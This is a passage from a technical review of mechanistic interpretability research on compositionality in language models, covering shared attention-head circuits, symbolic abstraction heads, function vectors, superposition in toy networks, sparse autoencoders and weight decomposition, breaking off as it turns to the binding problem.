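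Of the 32 most important heads for the two tasks, 25 (78%) were important for both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head mattered only for names, and three content gatherers only for colours. The overlap between tasks is usually smaller. In a task that requires a year later than a given one, only 3 of 18 components also belonged to the indirect-object circuit. A task about capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components with both circuits, all of them mover heads. The heads that copy an answer seem to serve many tasks, while the components that determine which answer to copy vary more.

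GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours on the table, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

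The researchers had to know the right answer to direct the heads, so this does not show that the model could almost solve the task by itself. Part of the improvement is also unsurprising, because the negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Redirecting that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Redirecting only the inhibition heads is more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, just as they do with repeated names. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works on colours as well, even though the model does not use it well in that task.

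### Sharing heads and sharing functions

The overlap shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues ranked heads by their direct effect on the output and compared the top ten for each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the top ten heads for the names task in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads in the colour task, and a fifth was a negative mover in both. The larger model apparently has more heads that can do the same job, and different ones have the largest direct effect in different tasks.

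Two tasks can thus share a function without sharing the heads that matter most. The difference is important for systematicity, though it may not be for describing the model's algorithm. A model that uses the same heads for names and colours has one copying mechanism, so whatever improves or damages it should affect both tasks. A model with two separate mechanisms may have learned to copy twice, and it could have learned one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar criticism of networks in general.

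### Narrow channels between heads

If several tasks use the same connection between heads, it should be possible to find that connection in the weights. The composition measure of Elhage and colleagues proved too noisy for this in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads known to interact often scored no higher than random pairs. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, solved the problem by first splitting each head's matrix into 64 simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

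$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part reads from the residual stream along one direction, $v_i$, and writes along another, $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. The connections stood out when the researchers computed the measure separately for each part. In one inhibition head, one part composed with a mover head more strongly than the others did, by five standard deviations. The duplicate-token head they studied used two parts to reach the inhibition heads. They found no such narrow channel from previous-token heads to induction heads, so not all composition works this way.

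Because one part can write only along a line, Merullo and colleagues could replace a head's entire output with a chosen point on that line. At one end, the mover head avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it avoided the second, whatever the names were. This supports the earlier finding that the heads pass on a position. However, the control is incomplete, since patching these channels between sentences almost removed the model's preference for the original answer but switched the answer to the other name in only 35% of cases.

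The same channel may explain a seemingly arbitrary failure in GPT-2 small. In the paper's laundry list task, a prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. The model gets worse as the list gets longer, and its accuracy depends on where the missing object appeared in the list. One dimension was not enough to select among more than two objects, so the researchers varied the outputs of three inhibition heads, each along one direction. The resulting three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each place in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

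Setting the signal to the region for the correct place raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four. The researchers again supplied the answer, this time by giving its place in the list, so the experiment shows that the mover heads can use a better signal than they normally get, but it does not prove that crowding causes all the errors. The mechanism is more general than a memorised pattern because it works for any objects, but it falls short of a full pointer because it works only for short lists.

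### Heads that represent variables

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables more abstract than a position in a list, using models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their main task uses random tokens arranged in the pattern ABA or ABB. The model sees two complete examples and the first two tokens of a third, which it has to complete. Llama-3.1 70B did so correctly 95% of the time. Because the tokens are random, it cannot have relied on familiar associations between them.

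Yang and colleagues proposed a circuit with three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens in each example and record at the third token whether that token plays the role of A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt read these roles and predict which role comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token with the predicted role in the unfinished example and copy it.

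Their main test separates roles from tokens by giving one token different roles in two prompts. A shortened version with one complete example shows how it works:

| Prompt | Pattern | Correct completion |
|---|---|---|
| cup tree cup, moon shoe | ABA | moon |
| tree cup cup, shoe moon | ABB | moon |

Both prompts have "cup" as the third token and "moon" as the answer. Suppose we run the model on the first prompt but replace the output of the symbol abstraction heads at "cup" with their output from the second prompt. If the heads carry only the token, the answer should not change. If they carry its role, the model should now treat the first prompt as ABB and answer "shoe", which is not the correct completion of either prompt. The replacement shifted the scores toward "shoe". The same method worked at the last position in middle layers, where the symbolic induction heads are. To find the retrieval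 heads, the researchers kept the rule fixed and swapped the two tokens of the unfinished example.

Removing any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. The researchers had to remove almost all of the least relevant heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The three-stage account held up in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models and on two further tasks, analogies between letter strings and between words. The evidence for GPT-2 was ambiguous.

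The variables are only partly abstract. Yang and colleagues compared head outputs across prompts and found that the outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were similar mainly when the role was the same. But they were also more similar when the tokens were the same, so they retain some information about the tokens. In the ABA and ABB task, the role amounts to "same as the first token" or "same as the second". According to the paper, the symbol abstraction heads compute it from a token's position within its example. The role is a variable in the sense that many tokens can fill it, but it may not differ much from the first-or-second signal in GPT-2 small.

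Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used a probe to test abstraction, mainly in Qwen3 models. They trained it to recognise patterns such as ABBA in sequences like "cat dog dog cat", then applied it to sequences made of entirely different words, like "oil pig pig oil". The probe transferred best in middle layers, where the identity of the visible token was also harder to read. This fits the three-stage account of where rules become independent of words, though a probe alone does not show that the model uses those rules.

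### Function vectors

Symbolic induction heads seem to be largely the same heads as function vector heads. Across the heads of the Llama model, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the scores for the two types. The correlation between the scores for symbolic induction heads and induction heads was only 0.13, so despite their name, symbolic induction heads are mostly not induction heads.

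In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a model prompts that demonstrate a task, such as producing antonyms, and summed the average outputs of a few attention heads. When they added this sum, which they called a function vector, to the residual stream in an unrelated prompt, the model often performed the task without any examples. The vector therefore works as an instruction that is separate from the words the model applies it to. Adding and subtracting function vectors could also, to some extent, produce a vector for a more complex task.

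What counts as a "small" number of heads varies. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) used 16 heads for models with 4 billion parameters and 80 for one with 27 billion. Its method of inserting function vectors did not work on Gemma 3 models, so the technique's reliability varies between models.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel) found that function vectors can largely replace the middle stage of the three-stage circuit. Adding a scaled function vector to prompts without any complete example raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The circuit could also be detected, and already worked, well before models became accurate. When a prompt had only one example, patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Examples in the prompt seem to strengthen a circuit that is already there, and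 a low score does not show that a model lacks the parts for a task.

MLP layers can also produce such vectors. In the talk *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, Pavlick (2024) described an experiment that took the output of an MLP layer while a model recalled the capital of Poland. Adding this vector while the model processed a nonsense text ending in "China" raised the score of "Beijing". The vector made the right capital the top prediction in 21.3% of cases, and a similar vector for the past tense made the right verb form the top prediction in 7.8%. The method did not work for relations in which one item has several answers, such as the categories an animal belongs to. The MLP layers also played no part when the prompt stated the capital and the model only had to copy it. A model can therefore use different mechanisms to answer the same question, depending on whether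 it must recall the answer or copy it from the prompt.

### One task, several mechanisms

Models that behave alike may also differ in how they apply a rule. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture only on ABA and ABB patterns. Three heads in an early layer met the tests for symbol abstraction heads, but the models had no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They seemed to hold both tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces at the last position, and later layers rotated these subspaces according to the rule until the correct token was where the output could use it.

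Li and Webb tested whether a model relies on an abstract representation of the rule. At the third token, they subtracted the average vector for one rule, added the average vector for another, and counted how often the answer changed to match the new rule. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, models solved new problems, but the answer changed in only 5% of cases. It changed in 95% of cases with the same vocabulary and ten rules, and almost always with two rules and at least 500 tokens. Varied training data thus seem to favour an abstract solution, and correct answers to new problems are not enough to show that a model has found one.

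A network made only of MLP layers, with no attention, also reached 100% on this measure. Li and Webb conclude that the Transformer architecture is not necessary for such mechanisms. Their result also shows that the measure can detect that a network uses a general representation of the rule, but not which components apply it. It is still unknown how the attention-free network applies the rule.

### Combining circuits

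If models build complex abilities from simpler ones, researchers might be able to combine the circuits for two operations into a circuit for a third. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this on a small encoder-decoder Transformer trained on ten string operations. These include "copy", which returns a string unchanged, "reverse", which reverses it, "swap", which exchanges its first and last symbols, "repeat", which writes it twice, and "echo", which writes its last symbol twice. For each operation, they searched for a circuit, meaning a small set of activations that reproduces the model's output when all other activations are fixed at their averages.

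The circuit for "copy" was the smallest and lay largely within the others. The circuits for "echo", "repeat" and "swap" could also copy, but the circuit for "copy" could not do their tasks. This is consistent with the model building the other operations on top of copying. But the circuits for "reverse", "swap" and "shift" (which moves the first symbol to the end) did worse than most on tasks other than their own, even though they had some of the largest overlaps.

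Mondorf and colleagues found that neither the circuit for "repeat" nor the one for "reverse" could perform "echo", but the two together did so with 78% accuracy. Although this might be composition, the full model had already learned "echo", and the union of the two circuits contains more of that model than either circuit alone, so it may simply have recovered enough of the parts that "echo" needs. Combining circuits can also damage what they did before, whereas subroutines in a program would not normally interfere with each other. The circuit for "reverse" was right up to 96% of the time by itself, but only 45% of the time when joined with the one for "swap".

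## How does superposition limit the combining of features?

Like circuits, features can interfere with each other, because a model represents them all in the same vectors. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but far more than 768 properties of a text can help predict its next word. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, the model could represent at most 768 features. Superposition avoids this limit by letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference when one feature is active and more when several are, so it mainly affects combinations of features.

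### A network with too few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the problem in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ features with artificial values. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector with only $m$ dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover the list from $h$:

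$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature *i*. To read the feature, the network measures how far $h$ points in that direction, adds a learned bias, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared differences between $x$ and $x'$, giving more weight to more important features.

Without the ReLU, the best the network can do is keep the $m$ most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, the number of features it stores depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all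 five in directions that form a pentagon.

For example, a network with one dimension for two features can keep one and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only one feature is active, $h$ is positive for the first and negative for the second, and the ReLU sets the inactive feature's negative reading to zero. The readings are wrong only when both features are active, because the features then cancel out.

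Suppose the two features are equally important, always either 0 or 1, and independently active with probability $p$. If the network keeps only one feature and outputs the average value of the other, its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. If it stores them in opposite directions along one dimension, its squared error is 2 whenever both are active, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Sharing the dimension is therefore better if $p$ is below one third. When each feature is active 5% of the time, the expected error from sharing is about a tenth of the error from keeping one feature.

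Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks switch abruptly between these solutions as sparsity and importance change. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly and found another solution. When both features are important and often active, the best network may give them nearly the same direction, so that it keeps a mixture of the two and cannot tell them apart. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which analyses the same kind of network, distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which directions overlap but the network still drops some features.

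### Three features in a plane

With three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is three directions at 120 degrees to each other. If the directions have length 1, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others. Leaving out the bias, the readings are:

| Features | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
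| (1, 0, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network represents a feature perfectly when it is the only one active. When two are active, each reduces the other's reading to half its true value. When all three are active, their vectors add up to zero and the network produces the same output as if none were.

The error with two active features comes from how the network reads the vector. If at least one of the three features were always inactive, a later component could recover the other two exactly by subtracting the lowest reading from all three and multiplying by 2/3. For (1, 1, 0), this returns 1, 1 and 0. But no component could recover all three features when they are equally active, because the vector is then zero. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the best combination to lose, because it is the least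 likely to occur when features are sparse and independent.

They also measure what share of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In the triangle, each feature gets $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14)$, or two thirds of a dimension. It gets half a dimension in an opposite pair and two fifths in a pentagon. When the researchers trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at fractions like these. They suspected that such neat geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) later reported that it also depends on how many features compete for space and how long training lasts.

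Three directions in a plane are an extreme case. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large model can fit many features with little overlap. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. But the overlaps add up. If 50 features with random directions are active at full strength, the error in reading any one of them is typically about a quarter of its true value. Keeping fewer features active reduces this error, which may be one reason for a model to delete information it no longer needs.

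### Familiar and unfamiliar combinations

Real features are not independent. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together in pictures, while some other features almost never appear together. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained toy networks on features that always occur together and on features that never do.

When features occur together, the network gives them perpendicular directions if there is room, so they don't interfere. With less room, it places them close to each other. With even less, it merges two features $a$ and $b$, keeping only their combination $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and losing the difference between them. Features that never occur together tend to share space, in opposite directions where possible.

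If language models do the same, interference should be lowest for familiar combinations and highest for new combinations of familiar parts. A model might represent "red" and "triangle" well together but "purple" and "cube" poorly, only because the second pair was rare in training. Its accuracy would probably decline gradually, but the pattern would still be the opposite of systematicity. Merging would be worse, because a model that stored only the sum of two features would have no separate parts to recombine.

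These inferences come from very small networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real models but were much less certain that the geometry would carry over. Anthropic's early experiments on real models gave interesting but inconclusive results, though it points to work by Wes Gurnee and others that found signs that language models store some simple linguistic features in superposition across small groups of neurons. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) still considered it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally correct or only useful in practice.

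### Composition and superposition compete for space

Researchers have long called a representation "distributed" if it spreads over many neurons. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the word covers two competing strategies. He uses an example that Simon Thorpe published in 1989, in which neurons that are either on or off represent 16 possible objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes.

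| Code | Neurons needed | How the code represents a green square |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron for green squares |
| Compositional | 8 | One neuron for green and one for squares |
| Dense | 4 | A pattern across all the neurons, none of which stands for green or for squares |
| Mixed | Fewer than 8 | A group of neurons for green and another group for squares |

The compositional code is the natural one for a systematic model, because a later component that has learned something about green things can apply it to a green square even if no green square appeared in training. With two objects, however, the code cannot record which colour goes with which shape, a problem the next section discusses. The dense code uses the fewest neurons, but a later component generally cannot pick out all green things, or all squares, with a weighted sum of the neurons.

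The local code is more flexible in one respect, although it looks wasteful. It lets a later neuron respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. With the compositional code, no weighted sum can do this. The wanted pair and the unwanted pair each include black, white, circle and triangle once, so their total scores are equal, and the two wanted objects cannot both score higher than both unwanted ones.

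The local code also shows why a successful probe for colour is weak evidence that a model has colour as a reusable part. The probe could learn to detect red objects by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. It would be right every time, even though nothing in the code represents redness separately from shape.

Olah's main argument is that a group of neurons can represent far fewer features if those features must combine freely. A group of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ possible states. If $n$ features can combine freely, they have $2^n$ combinations, and each needs its own state, so $n$ cannot exceed $m$. But if only one item is ever present at a time, each state can represent a different item, so the neurons can represent $2^m$ items. With 20 neurons, a model could store 20 freely combinable features, or about a million items that never combine.

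Sparsity allows a mixture. If exactly two features are active at a time, 20 neurons have enough states for every pair from a set of 1,448 features. This code can't represent combinations of three or more, but it has about 70 times as many features as a code with one neuron per feature. Thorpe's mixed code does this on a small scale. Since an object has only one colour and one shape, the colours can share neurons with each other, and so can the shapes, while any colour can still combine with any shape.

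The calculation is an upper limit. It doesn't show that a simple component could read the features. A residual stream also holds continuous values, so its capacity depends on noise and on how later layers read it. A related result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, applies to continuous values. Recovering $n$ features, of which at most $k$ are active, requires a number of dimensions roughly proportional to $k \log(n/k)$. If $k$ stays fixed, $n$ can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If instead each feature has a fixed chance of being active, $k$ rises with $n$, and Elhage and colleagues show that $n$ can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

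Superposition is compatible with compositional representations, but it limits how many features can combine at once. This limit may matter little for language, since any one sentence involves only a tiny fraction of what a model can represent. A model that uses superposition could be systematic when combining a few features but not when combining many.

### Computing with overlapping features

The experiments so far concern storage. Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition, using the absolute value as a simple example. Two neurons are enough to compute it for one feature, because

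$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

With two neurons for each feature, a network with 40 neurons could compute the absolute values of 20 features without using any neuron for more than one feature. The researchers gave it 100 features. When the features were usually active, each neuron handled only one. When they were sparse enough, neurons handled several features each, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more than 20 features. The experiment does not measure how much computation superposition adds, because the task also changes when the features become sparser.

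In some of these networks, the researchers could work out how features share a neuron. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ share a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(2a - \tfrac12 b)$. The network multiplies the result by 1/2 to estimate $|a|$ and by 2 to estimate $|b|$. If $b$ is −1 and $a$ is 0, the neuron's value is 1/2. The estimate for $|b|$ is then 1, which is correct, and the estimate for $|a|$ is 1/4, which is only slightly wrong. But if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the neuron's value is 2, and the estimate for $|b|$ is 4 when it should be 0. Another neuron prevents this error by strongly lowering the estimate for $|b|$ whenever $a$ is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. This works well as long as $a$ and $b$ are rarely active together. When they are, the second neuron may also suppress a correct estimate for $|b|$.

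The network computes the absolute value of every feature, but it does so with shared neurons and corrections that depend on which features tend to occur together. It has no reusable routine for this that it could apply to a new feature.

A Transformer can similarly spread one task over several attention heads. A single head cannot help to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without also promoting "keep … in bay". Anthropic trained small one-layer Transformers on data with more such incompatible triples of words than the models had heads. The models spread each triple over at least two heads, so studying one head in isolation would give a misleading picture of what it does. This result, too, comes only from toy models.

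Superposition also makes it harder to read an algorithm from a model's weights. If the directions for two features overlap, a useful connection from one feature to a later component also creates a weaker connection from the other, which may do nothing useful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these weaker connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than for one prompt at a time. A claim that a model applies one rule to all inputs needs such a general description.

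### Recovering the parts

To find out which features a real model combines, researchers first need a way to find the features. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on vectors $x$ from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two steps as

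$$f = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W^{\text{dec}} f + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a long list $f$ of numbers, none of them negative and nearly all zero. Researchers call the entries latents, to distinguish them from whatever features the model itself uses. The decoder has one direction for each latent, and it rebuilds $x$ as the sum of the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its value. Training minimises

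$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}(f)$$

where the first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector, $\mathcal{S}$ penalises having many or large active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. To interpret a latent, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Leask and colleagues trained eight of these autoencoders on GPT-2 small, each with between 768 and 98,304 latents. About 35 to 44 latents were active for a typical token, however many the autoencoder had. Many latents have a clear meaning, which is the main evidence that something like sparse, overlapping features exists in real language models. But the rebuilt vectors lose information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power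 used to train GPT-4.

### "Red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle"

The sparsity penalty that makes it possible to find features also favours combinations over parts. Suppose a model represents a red triangle as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with separate latents for "red" and "triangle" activates both, each with a value of 1. An autoencoder with a single latent for "red triangle" can rebuild the same vector by activating only that latent, with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. This lowers the penalty whether it counts the active latents or adds up their values.

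A small dictionary for three colours and three shapes might therefore have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. The larger dictionary makes a compositional model look as if it used a local code. Researchers who treated its latents as the model's own features would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised each coloured shape separately.

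The combined latent isn't always clearly a mistake. If red objects in the data are always triangles, nothing in the vectors distinguishes two features from one. Describing them as separate features is better only if "red" and "triangle" also occur apart, or if later layers use them separately. In toy models with known features, autoencoders sometimes learn combinations even when the parts occur apart, so some combined latents are mistakes.

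Larger dictionaries have two related problems. One is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. Leask and colleagues give an example in which a larger dictionary splits a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The other is absorption, which *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes as a general latent developing systematic gaps wherever a more specific one can respond instead. For example, a latent for "begins with e" may respond to every word that begins with "e" except "elephant", because the latent for "elephant" already includes the information about its first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns features in a hierarchy, from "punctuation mark" down to particular marks, to reduce such problems.

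Splitting and absorption can both lead researchers to underestimate how general a model's processing is. Absorption can make a rule for all words beginning with "e" seem to have an arbitrary exception, and splitting can make a single feature look like a collection of special cases. The autoencoder may have introduced these irregularities.

### Taking dictionaries apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger autoencoders add new features or only rearrange old ones. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If a latent improved the reconstructed vectors, it carried information the smaller autoencoder lacked. Latents that made the reconstruction worse duplicated information already there, and the researchers could use them to replace the smaller autoencoder's similar latents.

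Some of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, such as one for "make sure", had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. Others resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as one would expect if "blue square" had replaced "blue" and "square".

To test this, the researchers trained a second, "meta" autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, which had 49,152 latents for GPT-2 small. The meta autoencoder learned 2,304 simpler directions and described each original latent with about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The one for rugby included sports, words beginning with R and references to Ireland. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared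 with 20% for guessing. The simpler directions were similar to latents that an autoencoder of about the same size learned directly from GPT-2.

The direction for Einstein may resemble a sum of "scientist" and "German" because GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from reusable parts, or because the model has a separate Einstein feature and places it near related ones. The basic directions explained only 55% of the variance in the original ones, so the remainder could include something specific to Einstein. The experiment establishes more firmly that dictionary entries can be divided further, and that the number of parts a researcher finds depends on the size of the dictionary. It covered only two language models, and none of the largest dictionaries.

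Researchers have tried to train autoencoders that don't learn combinations of features. *C2R* (2026) presents a method that scored better than competing methods on measures of composition and absorption in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. But its measure of composition is the average similarity between each latent and its closest neighbour, and latents can have low similarity without being basic. A dictionary with only "red triangle", "blue square" and "green circle" would get a perfect score, although all three are combinations.

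Even a perfect dictionary would not show what happens when a model uses several features together. The decoder adds the directions of its latents, but the rest of the model is not linear, so two features may strengthen or suppress each other's effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes testing this directly by keeping or removing different subsets of a prompt's features, leaving everything else in the vector unchanged, and checking whether each subset's effect on the model's output is the sum of its members' effects. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests the autoencoders themselves on artificial vectors made from up to 100 known features in 50 dimensions. Because the features are known, it can check whether the latents for a combination are predictable from those for its parts.

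### Features that are not single directions

Sparse autoencoders treat each feature as a single direction, with a value for how strongly it is present, but some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a feature irreducibly multidimensional if it cannot be divided into smaller features that are either independent or never occur together. They used sparse autoencoders to search for such features automatically and found examples in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

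The days of the week are one example. Leask and colleagues describe a group of latents in GPT-2 whose combined output for the names of the days forms a cycle. An idealised version would put day $d$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

on a circle. Neither coordinate means anything by itself, and they are not independent, since together they must give a point on the circle. So the plane as a whole is the feature.

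A model that represents the days of the week on a circle could move two days forward from any day, including from Saturday to Monday, by rotating two sevenths of a full turn. This would be a general operation, whereas seven unrelated directions would require a separate fact for each day. However, the existence of a circle does not show that a model calculates with it.

Days on a circle cannot be combined by addition, though. Adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gives one that points towards Tuesday, and the vectors for all seven days add up to zero, just as those for the three features in the plane did. This matters little if a position only has to represent one day. The overlap between days is also useful, because neighbouring days have similar vectors, whereas the overlap between unrelated features in superposition is only noise.

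A sparse autoencoder may split such a circle into a separate latent for each day, which hides the order that makes the circle useful. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the method's main shortcomings. It treats a vector as an unordered bag of features, even though the arrangement of features seems to reflect their meaning. They consider it refuted that all features are one-dimensional, but find good support for the weaker claim that many concepts correspond to directions. The distinction between continuous and discrete features may not be sharp. In a toy model whose features were evenly spaced around a circle, Anthropic saw signs that the network divided the circle into discrete units, but called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that some of them reflected failures of training.

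### Decomposing the weights

Directions in a model's vectors describe the information that it processes but not the operations that it performs. A newer approach therefore decomposes the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a small language model into a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each part, or subcomponent, reads from the vector along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. Merullo and colleagues found channels between attention heads using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into parts of the same form. But it gives at most as many parts as the matrix has dimensions, and its directions must be perpendicular. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more parts, with overlapping directions, so their method can in principle separate operations on features in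 superposition.

A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down so that as few subcomponents as possible count as necessary, but the model's output must stay nearly the same when the researchers weaken or remove any combination of the unnecessary ones. They cannot test every combination, so they test random ones and others that an optimiser has chosen to change the output as much as possible.

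This requirement discourages splitting one general operation into many narrow copies. If the method marked only one copy as necessary for each token, the output would have to stay the same even when the other copies were switched on, but their contributions would add up and distort it. An autoencoder has no such requirement, because its inactive latents never affect the rebuilt vector.

The researchers trained the model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters, on ordinary text. It is larger and more realistic than the toy models but far smaller than current language models. The decomposition could use up to 38,912 subcomponents. It used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position. When the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight, the number used, counted slightly differently, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, in transcoders,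 which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of latents used grew almost in proportion to the number available. The limited set of subcomponents is some evidence that the model reuses the same operations in different contexts, but it doesn't show that those operations work on new combinations.

The method also changes the picture of attention. Most of the query and key subcomponents had weights in every head of their layer, so the natural units of attention may not be single heads. The QK circuit of each head *h* becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

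$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\,\left(U_{Q,c}^{h} \cdot U_{K,c'}^{h}\right) V_{K,c'}^\top$$

The second layer had 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which gives 720 possible pairs. For example, one query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be", and one key subcomponent responds to words that often come before them, such as "there" and "it". The attention score between two positions is the sum of the contributions from all the query-key pairs, so a few dozen subcomponents can produce many different attention patterns.

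How well the subcomponents account for the model's behaviour depends on the test. With all of them switched on, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original model did after 82% of its training. When the subcomponents marked as unnecessary were randomly weakened, it did only as well as the original after 27% of training, and with only the necessary ones switched on, after 8% to 12%. The decomposition also failed when the optimiser had more steps to search for damaging combinations. The divergence between the two models' outputs was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, compared with 67 when all the weight matrices were set to zero. Some subcomponents marked as unnecessary can therefore still severely disrupt the model's output in certain combinations.

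Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when their input was positive and the other when it was negative. If so, the method had combined two computations in one subcomponent, much as the toy network stores two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions.

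## How do models keep track of which item belongs with which?

A plain sum of features doesn't record which colour goes with which shape, or which item has which role in a relation. Psychologists call this the binding problem. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck sitting on a capybara. If a model adds a vector for "duck" to a vector for "capybara", it gets the same result as for a capybara sitting on a duck.

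Wattenberg and Viégas sort most of the proposed solutions into three groups. Two of them, matrix binding and tensor products, encode the whole arrangement in one vector. The third uses references between tokens.

### Binding inside one vector

In matrix binding, a network transforms each item according to its role before adding. With two fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, the ordered pair $(x, y)$ becomes

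$$r = Ax + By$$

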